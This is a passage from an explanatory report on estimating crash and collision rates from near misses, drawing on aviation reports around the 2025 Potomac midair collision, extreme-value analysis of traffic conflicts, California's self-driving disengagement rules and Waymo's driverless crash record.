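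People would take a long time to notice the mistake, because a catastrophe happened about once every 9.2 years before the change and about once every 9.6 years after it. Meanwhile, a manager whose bonus depended on the total number of near misses would have good reason to concentrate on activity A.

Counting the activities separately solves the problem only if the analyst can estimate p for each one. Activity B produces one catastrophe in ten years on average, so past accidents would give a very rough estimate of its p. The analyst also has to know which differences matter. A near miss at night may be much more dangerous than one in daylight, even if staff record both under the same activity.

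### Voluntary reports of aviation near misses

The best-known collection of near misses in aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential NASA scheme set up after the crash of TWA Flight 514. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the scheme handles reports. Specialists screen each report for hazards and alert the organisations concerned to anything critical. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database that goes back to 1988.

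One such report, from April 2024, describes an airline crew approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport who received an alert about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below them. They never saw the helicopter, and controllers had not warned them about it. The pilot recommended better separation between arriving airliners and the helicopters that fly along the river.

Reporting is voluntary, unlike in nuclear power, so nobody knows what share of close encounters the database contains, and a rate cannot be calculated from it. A crew may never notice the other aircraft, or may see it and not think the encounter worth reporting.

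The reported share can also vary with the severity of the event. Suppose staff in the two-activity example report 10% of near misses in activity A and 80% in activity B. The organisation receives 170 reports a year, and multiplying that number by the average ratio gives 0.019 catastrophes, less than a fifth of the true figure. To correct for this, an analyst would need an independent count of near misses in each activity.

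### Radar counts and collision-risk models

Radar records aircraft positions whether or not anyone files a report, so analysts can use it to count close encounters and divide by the number of flights. They can also count losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Such a count gives the precursor rate, but converting it to a collision rate still requires p.

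Collision-risk models estimate p from the sizes of the aircraft and the distribution of their positions. P. G. Reich, a British researcher, developed an influential model in the 1960s to help decide how far apart parallel routes over the North Atlantic should be. It treats each aircraft as a box and calculates how often navigation errors would make two boxes overlap. Suppose 10,000 pairs of aircraft pass each other on neighbouring routes each year. If errors cause a sideways overlap in 1 in 100,000 passes, and the aircraft also overlap in height in a quarter of those cases, the expected number of collisions is 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.25 = 0.025 a year, or one every 40 years.

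The multiplication is valid only if sideways and vertical errors are independent. The small probability of a sideways overlap also comes from the extreme tail of the error distribution, where there are few measurements. The model further assumes that nobody notices the error and turns away, which is reasonable over an ocean without radar. Near an airport, where controllers, warning systems and pilots can all intervene, the calculation needs another factor:

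collision rate = rate of passes × probability of sideways overlap × probability of vertical overlap × probability that nobody avoids the collision.

The last factor is the hardest to measure because radar shows how close two aircraft came after everyone had reacted, not how close they would have come if no one had.

### The January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet on approach to Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The helicopter was flying Route 4, a charted helicopter route that passed close to the approach path for runway 33.

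The NTSB's investigators found many earlier close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The counts depended heavily on the source.

| Source | Period | Events | Approximate number per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| FAA near-midair-collision database | 1987–2021 | 30 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8 |
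| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Automatic commands to airliners to climb or descend | 2021–2024 | 78 | 20 |
| Radar: within 1,500 ft sideways and 200 ft vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | 26 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 ft vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,700 |

The highest figure is more than 5,000 times the lowest, partly because the sources use different definitions and partly because people don't report every event. One air traffic safety specialist, who waited until her retirement was final before speaking to investigators, described several occasions when staff didn't report events even though they were required to. Military aircraft made 79% of helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the accident, but none of the 24 events that the Army's own near-miss system recorded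 between October 2019 and February 2025 happened there.

Automatic measurements could mislead too. An airliner's collision-avoidance system first announces nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, commands the pilots to climb or descend. Flights near Reagan received 13.9 such commands per 10,000, compared with a national average of 21.7, so the airport looked safer than average by this measure. But the system suppresses these commands below 900 feet during descent, which is where airliners came closest to Route 4. On the night of the accident, the jet's crew heard a traffic announcement about 20 seconds before the collision but received no command to climb or descend. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could issue commands down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. That figure applies to the circumstances of this accident and does not measure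 how often they arise.

The FAA's air traffic organisation held most of the data, including the radar records and the controllers' reports, but it did not routinely combine the distance measurements. Its automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken the rules and classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had its own pilots' reports and delayed summaries of industry data, but no access to the radar measurements. The Army did not take part in the industry's data-sharing programme or ask the FAA for data. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had triggered warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

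The radar data came closest to supporting a rate. Airliners made 944,179 flights to or from the airport in the 39 months analyzed, so the 85 closest encounters amount to about 1 in 11,000 flights, or 0.009%. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, which does not match its own counts.) A simple collision-risk calculation shows how much the result depends on the definition of an encounter. It assumes that two aircraft collide if they pass within 60 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically, roughly the dimensions for a regional jet and a helicopter, and that every miss distance within the radar limits is equally likely.

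| Radar limits | Encounters | Chance of collision per encounter | Expected collisions in 39 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile sideways, 400 ft vertically | 15,214 | 0.05% | 7.5 |
| 600 ft sideways, 400 ft vertically | 210 | 0.5% | 1.1 |
| 1,500 ft sideways, 200 ft vertically | 85 | 0.4% | 0.34 |

No collision happened in those 39 months. If the top row were right, the chance of that would have been 1 in 1,800. The assumption that all distances are equally likely is clearly wrong over that range. It would put about 1,900 of the 15,214 encounters within the closest limits, but radar found 85, because routes, controllers and pilots were keeping most aircraft apart.

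The two lower rows imply a collision about every three years or every ten years, and both are consistent with the record. Both rates could be too high if pilots continued to steer away from each other within the last few hundred feet. But the danger would be much greater than these averages on flights where a crew had failed to see the other aircraft. Pilots near the airport often relied on visual separation, keeping their distance by watching the other aircraft, and the radar data do not show when they did. About two-thirds of the automatic commands that helicopters triggered came at night. To estimate p, an analyst would have needed to know how often visual separation failed in darkness and how close the aircraft then came.

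The absence of collisions was not enough to estimate p either. By the rule of three, 85 encounters without a collision rule out only a collision probability above 3.5% per encounter, and 39 months without a collision rule out only a rate above about 0.9 a year. Including the accident gives one collision in 86 encounters. That figure is probably too high for airports in general, because investigators examined this airport only after a collision had happened there. A less biased estimate would combine encounters from every airport where helicopters and airliners share airspace, but the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA create one and publish a database of such events.

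The data therefore justified a strong warning about this location but could not provide a reliable collision rate. The warning did not require the radar counts. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport's tower then formed a working group on helicopters, which proposed moving or removing the section of Route 4 beside the airport, but the FAA did not adopt the proposal. The FAA also refused the group's request to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, because it used that term for hazards on the ground. The NTSB listed the route's position, the failure to review available data and the failure to act on such recommendations among the probable causes of the accident.

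## Extrapolating from how close road users came to a crash

The collision estimates for Reagan National Airport were based on the assumption that all miss distances within the radar limits were equally likely. Road-safety researchers can avoid this assumption by measuring how close road users came to colliding, fitting a curve to the closest cases and extending it to the point of contact. The curve gives an estimate of p, the probability that a near miss becomes a crash, even for a site with no recorded crashes.

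### Measuring traffic conflicts

A traffic conflict is a situation in which two road users risk colliding unless one changes course or speed. Engineers have counted conflicts since the late 1960s because even a busy intersection may take several years to produce enough crashes for a reliable rate, according to Davis, Hourdos and Xiong's *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*.

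Researchers commonly use two measures of closeness. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept the same course and speed. It falls as they approach and rises once someone brakes or swerves, so its minimum shows how close they came. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Both measures reach zero in a crash.

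Early studies compared the number of conflicts at each site with its crash record. Some found more crashes at sites with more conflicts, but others found no relation or the opposite. Davis and colleagues suggest that these mixed results may partly come from counting mild and serious conflicts together, since their chances of ending in a crash differ. Swedish researchers counted only conflicts in which the road users were less than 1.5 seconds from colliding when one of them began to brake or swerve, and estimated on the order of one crash per 100,000 of these.

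A short post-encroachment time does not always mean danger. Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, found clusters of short times when slow queues blocked an intersection. Including these cases could overstate the risk, but dropping them would make a congested intersection look safe. The simple version of time to collision can also mislead, because it assumes straight paths and constant speeds. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, instead project each vehicle forward as a turning rectangle and check whether it would touch another vehicle or a kerb.

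### Extending the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset. To apply it to conflicts, an analyst chooses a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds to collision, and records how far below it each conflict went, which is called the excess. A conflict that came within 1.1 seconds of collision has an excess of 0.4 seconds, and a crash, at zero seconds, has an excess of 1.5 seconds.

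For a wide range of distributions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that an excess is greater than y is then

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale and ξ is the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). The result is similar to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution even if the quantities themselves are not normal.

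If excesses over a threshold settle into one family of curves as the threshold rises, raising it further must give another curve from that family. The generalised Pareto family has this property. If the threshold rises by s, the new excesses still follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same shape ξ, but the scale changes from σ to σ + ξs.

The scale determines how large a typical excess is, and the shape determines how quickly large excesses become rare. With a shape of zero, each further tenth of a second cuts the remaining cases by the same proportion. A positive shape gives a longer tail. With a negative shape, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

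Suppose that the threshold is 1.5 seconds and the scale is 0.3. The table shows what four shapes imply.

| Shape | Expected conflicts under 1 second, per 100 | Expected conflicts under 0.5 seconds, per 100 | Chance that a conflict becomes a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 21 | 5.6 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 19 | 3.6 | 0.67% |
| −0.1 | 16 | 1.7 | 0.10% |
| −0.2 | 13 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the shape parameter drops from +0.1 to −0.1, the number of conflicts under 1 second falls by a quarter, but the chance of a crash falls by a factor of 18. At −0.2, the tail ends exactly where a crash would begin, so the chance of a crash is zero.

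### Whether a sample can reveal the shape

A typical sample is too small to distinguish these shapes. When the true shape is near zero, the standard error of its estimate is about 1/√n for n independent conflicts. With 100 conflicts, the standard error is 0.1, so a 95% interval around zero would run from about −0.2 to +0.2 and include every shape in the table. If the scale is also estimated from the data, a best estimate of 0.67% for the chance of a crash would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.1% to 4%. An 80% chance of distinguishing a shape of −0.1 from zero would require about 750 conflicts.

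The estimated shape also depends on modelling choices. At one Indiana intersection, Songchitruksa and Tarko took the two shortest post-encroachment times from each 15-minute period, 62 in all, and estimated a shape of −0.24 with a standard error of 0.06. When they let the scale vary with the volume of crossing traffic, the estimate changed to −0.06, with a standard error of 0.13.

If the threshold includes too many mild conflicts, the generalised Pareto formula may not fit, but a stricter threshold leaves fewer data. Analysts often choose a threshold from a range over which the estimated parameters stay roughly constant, or simply take the closest 5%, 10% or 12% of conflicts.

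*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing the threshold at three signalised intersections in Surrey, British Columbia. At one of them, a threshold of 0.9 seconds gave a shape parameter of −0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to −0.05. A model that put the threshold near 1.6 seconds gave −0.48, with an interval from −0.53 to −0.42. The intervals do not overlap because each covers only the uncertainty that remains after choosing the threshold and model.

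### Predicted and recorded crashes

Early validation studies found some agreement between predicted and recorded crashes, but their estimates were very imprecise. Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed Indiana intersections for eight hours each and compared their predictions of right-angle crashes with four years of records. They found a promising relationship but a large variance. In a simulation, the method needed a few weeks of observation at a site to match the precision of a three-year crash count.

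*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) used 4,189 lane changes on 29 freeway segments, each observed for about three hours. The estimated crash numbers varied so much that the study recommended comparing sites by return level instead. A return level is the closeness to a crash that traffic is expected to reach once in a given period, so estimating it can require less extrapolation than estimating the crash rate.

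Yue and colleagues used 11 hours of video of their three intersections to predict daytime rear-end crashes. They compared the predictions with insurance records for 2013–2015, which listed 14, 1 and 10 such crashes respectively. An intersection with 3.3 of these crashes a year should average about 0.003 in four hours of daylight, so the method must extrapolate far beyond what was filmed.

They tested two established ways of setting the threshold and five hybrid models. A hybrid model fits all the conflicts, using a familiar distribution for the milder ones and the generalised Pareto for the closest. It estimates the threshold along with its other parameters. The table gives crashes per year with 95% intervals.

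| Method | 72 Ave and 128 St (4 hours) | 72 Ave and 132 St (3 hours) | Fraser Hwy and 168 St (4 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crashes | 4.7 (2.6–7.8) | 0.3 (0–1.9) | 3.3 (1.6–6.1) |
| Threshold chosen from graphs | 23.8 (0.5–390) | 0.2 (0–257) | 357 (25–1,268) |
| Threshold for closest 15%, adjusted for traffic | 44.1 (9.7–174) | 6.5 (0–67) | 199 (47–648) |
| Gamma hybrid | 13.2 (0.1–108) | 2.7 (0–27) | 131 (3.1–578) |
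| Normal hybrid | 6.0 (0–166) | 0.0 (0–2.4) | 3.7 (0–279) |
| Lognormal hybrid | 5.3 (0–52) | 0.0 (0–2.1) | 3.5 (0–38) |

The lognormal hybrid gave the closest crash predictions overall and fitted the conflict data best of the five hybrids. But a good fit to conflicts did not reliably produce good crash predictions. At Fraser Highway, the threshold for the closest 15% predicted 199 crashes a year, although it fitted slightly better than the lognormal hybrid. The gamma hybrid, which had the second-best fit of the five, predicted 131, while the normal hybrid fitted much worse and predicted 3.7. Most of the data are mild conflicts, so a model can fit them well and still estimate the tail badly.

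The lognormal hybrid's accuracy is also less certain than its average predictions make it look. With typical traffic and each parameter set to its average estimate, the model's tail ends between 0.01 and 0.25 seconds short of a crash at all three intersections, so it predicts no crashes. The predictions of 5.3 and 3.5 therefore come from other parameter values that the data allow, some of which imply dozens of crashes a year.

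Computer simulation can produce more hours of traffic, including for roads that nobody has built. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated one hour of traffic at each of five signalised intersections in Leeds and repeated each simulation five times. They compared a standard model, in which cars follow fixed driving rules, with a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic.

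The rule-based model, which had not been calibrated to the sites, gave invalid or zero predictions at every site. For the machine-learning model, a tail was fitted to each repeat and the predictions were averaged. All five averages fell within the 95% intervals for the recorded crashes. The intersection with the most crashes had 2.67 a year, with an interval of 1.15 to 5.25, and the prediction was 4.25.

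This is a weak test because the intervals are wide. The same guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five intervals, though nobody could have chosen that number without crash data. The results also depended on how Liu and colleagues combined the repeats. When they pooled the conflicts from all five before fitting the tail, only three predictions fell within the intervals. At one intersection, the prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, compared with 1 recorded.

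### Whether crashes continue the pattern of near misses

More video would reduce the sampling error, but the method also requires crashes to lie on the same continuum as near misses. When a driver sees the danger and brakes, braking slightly later would make the time to collision slightly shorter, and braking late enough would result in a crash. Crashes in which the driver never looked may not lie on this continuum, because they come from a failure that rarely appears among the near misses.

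Campbell and colleagues raised this problem when they first applied extreme value theory to driving in 1996. They used three measures of closeness from instrumented cars following other vehicles, and for each one the fitted curve gave crashes a probability of zero. They warned that the method is valid only if crashes and ordinary driving come from the same probability distribution.

Davis and colleagues express the point as a mixture of normal driving and close calls:

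P(crash) = P(crash | normal) × P(normal) + P(crash | close call) × P(close call).

Data from normal driving can reveal the first conditional probability but generally not the second. Suppose that 1 conflict in 1,000 involves a driver who isn't looking, and that half of these end in a crash. In all other conflicts, the driver brakes in time, and the tail of their distribution stops short of a crash. The true chance of a crash is then 1 in 2,000 per conflict. But a sample of 200 conflicts has an 82% chance of including no inattentive driver. An analyst who correctly fitted the tail of such a sample would conclude that crashes were impossible.

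Inattention can also turn a mild situation into a crash. Davis and colleagues rank situations by the minimum evasive action needed to prevent a collision, and show that crashes can come from any level. If a car ahead slows gently, light braking will prevent a collision, but a driver who does not brake will still hit it. If the driver is attentive, the same situation may look too harmless on video to count as a conflict.

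The Leeds simulations show how badly the extrapolation can fail when crashes have a different cause. At the intersection where the fitted tail predicted 4.25 crashes a year, the simulated cars crashed 27 times in five hours. That is a rate of 47,304 a year, more than 10,000 times the prediction. Liu and colleagues think the simulator's model was trained on too few real crashes to reproduce how people cause them. The result shows that realistic near misses can occur alongside crashes that the fitted tail does not predict, though it doesn't show that human crashes depart as sharply from the tail's predictions.

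One possible remedy is to let the fitted curve depend on an observable variable that separates the kinds of driving, such as whether the driver was looking at the road, though roadside video rarely shows where drivers are looking.

### Conflicts caused by a failure to respond

Andrew Tarko, a civil engineer at Purdue University, proposed restricting the data to conflicts in which someone failed to respond in time. In *Estimating the Conflict-Crash Relationship* (2022), Tarko identifies these conflicts by a short time to collision together with unusually strong and abrupt braking. Knowingly following another car closely does not count, because no one has failed to respond.

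The analyst then treats the shortfall below the threshold as a response delay. If the threshold is 1.5 seconds and the driver's evasive action leaves a minimum of 1.1 seconds, the delay is 0.4 seconds. A driver who does not respond within 1.5 seconds crashes. This puts late and absent responses on one scale, with never looking up as the extreme case of looking up late.

Tarko (2018), in *Estimating the expected number of crashes with traffic conflicts and the Lomax Distribution*, argues that the delays of drivers who are initially unaware of a hazard follow a Lomax distribution. This distribution results if each driver has a constant chance per moment of responding, and that rate varies between drivers according to a gamma distribution. The probability of a delay longer than x is

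(1 + θx)^(−k).

This is a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of 1/k. The assumption makes the shape always positive, so Tarko's method can never give a crash probability of zero. The fits to conflicts in Surrey and to the machine-learning simulations in Leeds all gave negative shapes, but those datasets included conflicts of every kind, so they do not directly contradict a positive shape for failures alone.

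The parameters θ and k are hard to estimate together because, as Tarko found, many different pairs fitted a sample almost equally well but gave considerably different crash probabilities. He therefore sets θ to 1 divided by the threshold, a choice he acknowledges is arbitrary, and estimates only k. The chance that a conflict results in a crash is then 2^(−k). With k = 7.82, the value in his simulated example, 100 conflicts would result in about 0.44 crashes on average.

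He tested this shortcut on repeated samples of 100 simulated delays, using 11 values of θ. For seven of those values, the 90% interval for k missed the true k, but the interval for the expected number of crashes always included the true expected number. Random variation affected the result more than the choice of θ did. Even if θ is correct, 100 conflicts determine k only to within about 10%, which gives a 90% range of roughly 0.2 to 1.1 crashes.

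The best evidence for the approach comes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded ordinary people driving instrumented cars. *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems*, a Purdue dissertation that Tarko supervised, used acceleration records to select conflicts in which the driver had responded to a failure. The estimated number of crashes was similar to the number reported. The estimate also stabilised as the threshold became stricter, which the theory predicts.

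Drivers who are asleep or unconscious are still hard to account for. Their chance of responding is close to zero, and how many of them the Lomax distribution allows for depends on the assumed gamma distribution. A sample of drivers who responded in time contains little information about them. Cameras inside cars could help by showing how often drivers close their eyes or look away for longer than the time available to react.

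## Disengagements and minor crashes of self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if something goes wrong. A disengagement is a switch from automated driving to human control during a test drive. Researchers have often studied disengagements as possible precursors because they are much more common than crashes and California collected counts of them for more than a decade. Minor crashes of cars with no driver are a better precursor, and there are now enough of them to analyse.

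### What California asked companies to count

The car starts some disengagements itself, when it detects a fault or a situation it cannot handle. The safety driver starts others, after noticing a problem the car has not detected. Drivers started about half of a sample of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016 (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021, *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*). In a later study of several companies, drivers started only a quarter. Some companies also planned disengagements by introducing faults.

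California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report disengagements under rules that date from 2014. The legal definition covered cases where the technology had failed or safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. Each year, companies reported how many miles they had tested, and where and why each disengagement had happened. They did not have to report tests in simulation, on private roads or in other states. Cars in commercial service under a deployment permit were also exempt. The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

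### Why the rate is not a safety indicator

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that many disengagements are near misses and that engineers can learn from them, but they object to using disengagements per mile to measure safety. A disengagement requires a situation on the road and a reaction to it by the car or the driver, so the rate depends on the driver as well as the software.

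Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, because they doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. They also miss dangers that the car has missed too, and if luck prevents a crash, nobody records the event.

A falling number of disengagements would still suggest better software if drivers always made these errors at the same rate, but Zhao and colleagues argue that they don't. As the software improves and drivers need to intervene less often, they pay less attention, trust the car more, and become less likely to intervene when it matters. Managers also affect the count by deciding when drivers should intervene, and a company that expects the public to judge it by its disengagement rate has an incentive to lower that rate even if its cars become no safer.

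The table gives invented figures per million test miles, on the assumption that every dangerous software error leads to a crash unless the driver catches it.

| Situation | Dangerous errors | Caught by driver | Crashes in testing | Needless takeovers | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 98 | 2 | 102 | 200 |
| This year: much better software | 50 | 49 | 1 | 51 | 100 |
| This year: slightly better software, less watchful driver | 80 | 72 | 8 | 28 | 100 |
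| This year: worse software, orders to intervene less | 110 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

Disengagements halve in all three versions of this year, so the disengagement count can't be used to tell them apart. Crashes in testing also halve in one version, but they rise fourfold in another and tenfold in the last. If the company removed the driver, the crash rate would equal the number of dangerous errors, which could be anywhere from 50 to 110.

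If engineers fix the obvious mistakes first, the remaining errors may also be harder to catch, and the driver or an automatic backup system may stop a smaller share of them.

Zhao and colleagues make a separate objection to extrapolating the trend, although they had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found the forecasts useful for planning tests. A downward trend does not mean that every software update is an improvement, and a decision about safety concerns the latest version, for which there is the least evidence. Suppose that a series of updates has reduced dangerous failures to one per million miles, and the next update raises them to five. The fleet will drive 200,000 miles on average before the first dangerous failure, and until then the model will keep predicting further improvement.

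The trend in disengagements might still supply a prior for a Bayesian estimate of the accident rate if analysts could remove the needless takeovers and find the hazards that everyone missed. That would require better monitoring than the official reports provided.

### How often a crash followed

Song and colleagues cite calculations by Banerjee and colleagues, based on California's data for 2014–2016, that 23% of crashes involved a disengagement and 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. The 0.8% is probably too high because it appears to include crashes without a disengagement. Companies reported about 5,300 disengagements and 42 crashes in that period, and 42 is 0.8% of 5,300. Counting only the ten or so crashes that involved a disengagement would give about 0.2%.

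For a driverless car, p is the probability that a situation of this kind ends in a crash when nobody can take over. The 23% is not an estimate of p because it is the share of crashes that involved a disengagement, rather than the share of disengagements that ended in a crash. The 0.8% is not one either, because it describes what happened after a person took control.

The share of disengagements that end in a crash does not determine p, the probability that the car would have crashed if no one had taken over. Suppose that 8 out of 1,000 disengagements end in a crash. If the drivers prevented another 92 crashes, a driverless car would have crashed 100 times in the same situations, and p would be 10%. But if all 8 crashes happened because a sudden takeover surprised the driver of the car behind, and the other takeovers were unnecessary, p would be zero.

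Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes from 2015–2019 in which the car had been driving itself, and found a disengagement in 24% of them. The next event after a disengagement was a collision 68% of the time. Because the sample consists entirely of crashes, this figure doesn't show that disengagements are very dangerous.

Crash rates from cars with safety drivers have a similar problem. Song and colleagues warn that these rates do not measure the automated system, since human drivers were intervening. In the same period, Waymo had 15 crashes per million test miles and Cruise, owned by General Motors, had 67. The American average for passenger cars in 2018 was about 4.4, but that figure leaves out many minor collisions that people never report.

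### The 2026 rules

California's last annual disengagement reports covered more than 9 million test miles between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025. Nearly half of those miles were driven with no driver in the car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). New rules approved on 28 April 2026 ended the reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that stakeholders had asked for a replacement focused on system failures.

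The table summarises the final text of the rules for testing and of California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which covers commercial deployment.

| What companies must report | During testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves them | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures after which a person took over | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
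| Hard braking | Monthly | No |

The Assembly's summary describes system-failure reports as required under both kinds of permit, but the final text requires them only when someone in the driver's seat took over, which excludes commercial driverless taxis. The new requirements for test cars, except for crash reports, started 120 days after the rules took effect.

A takeover now counts only if a system failure prompted it, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". This should remove many needless takeovers from the count, but it may also remove some of the most informative near misses, such as a single misjudgement after which the car would have hit a cyclist if the driver had not grabbed the wheel. The count still depends on how vigilant the driver is and what the company considers a failure. The rules do close one loophole by requiring companies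 to report a failure even if their simulations predict that it would have been harmless.

Hard braking depends less on the safety driver. Under the testing rules that the California DMV adopted, an event counts as hard braking if the automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s. The company must report the distance to the object and the closing speed. An analyst can use these to calculate the time to collision, as in studies of traffic conflicts.

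Reports of braking events may miss the most dangerous failures, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not brake. They also include harmless events in which a car brakes unnecessarily. Reports are required only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, which excludes many city streets.

### Crashes without a driver

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis and publishes its crash record. The taxis have no safety driver whose vigilance could affect the crash count, and a crash is harder to overlook than a close call. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

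The company counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It gives each difference as a percentage and as a number of crashes, which together imply the approximate totals in the table. The figures for all injury crashes come from *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) and cover crashes through the end of March.

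| Outcome | Miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 221 million | 862 | 155 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | 271 million | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 271 million | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance alone cannot explain these differences. If the crashes follow a Poisson process and the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in airbag crashes is about 78% to 86%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, from 85% to 99%, because it is based on only three events.

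The larger uncertainty is the benchmark, which Waymo chose and calculated. Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers only if humans' true rate of airbag crashes were less than a fifth of the benchmark. An error that large seems unlikely, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* notes that an earlier analysis of 56 million miles passed peer review.

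In 45% of the crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. These small crashes are the most common events in the record, but Waymo says that it cannot reliably estimate how often human drivers have them. Without that rate, they cannot be used to judge whether self-driving cars are better or worse than human drivers.

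The miles a fleet has driven in a single city can also be too few to show whether it is safer than human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta through March, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having no serious crashes.

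Zhao and colleagues' warning about software updates also applies to crash data. The 271 million miles include many software versions, so the most recent miles are the most relevant. The March edition of Waymo's figures implies 50 expected serious crashes and 3 actual ones, so in the following three months about 8 more were expected and none occurred. By the rule of three, the rate of serious crashes in those months was at most about 37% of the human rate, with 95% confidence.

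### How far the record reaches for fatal crashes

About 40,000 Americans die in traffic collisions each year, according to the Assembly's paper, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year. That is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At this rate, the expected number of deaths over Waymo's distance is

271 million × 1.2 per 100 million ≈ 3.3.

If there had been no deaths, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, only slightly below the national average. But since 2021, companies have reported two deaths in crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If both deaths happened in crashes of driverless Waymo cars, the limit would rise to 2.3, almost twice the national average. The record would then be compatible with no reduction in deaths, even though it shows a large reduction in airbag crashes.

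The national average is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes rural roads and a lot of fast driving. If human drivers in Waymo's areas killed people at half the national rate, a fleet as safe as those drivers would have had only 1.6 expected deaths and a 19% chance of none.

Driving more miles would help, but slowly. Suppose a driverless fleet's true death rate is 80% below the national average. Starting from zero miles, the fleet would need to drive about 520 million miles to have an 87% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below average. At Waymo's present pace of about 4 million miles a week, that would take two and a half years, and the software would keep changing during that time.

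Zhao and colleagues propose combining the road record with engineering evidence, such as tests of a backup system that can stop the car safely. An assessor states only a limited belief, for example a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than some very low goal ε. Their method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this belief. If there are no deaths in n miles, the probability that the car is safer than human drivers, whose death rate is h, is at least

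θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−hn)].

An assessor might start with 50% confidence that a self-driving car meets a goal of being 100 times safer than the national average. After 271 million miles without a death, the assessor can claim at least 96% confidence that the car is safer than the average human driver. If the initial confidence was 10%, that lower bound is only 74%.

A single death could reduce this guaranteed figure to almost nothing. Under the stated belief, a car that meets the goal might hardly ever kill anyone, and a death would then strongly suggest that the car had missed the goal. To avoid this, the assessor would need to justify a more detailed prior.

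### Whether human severity ratios apply to a machine

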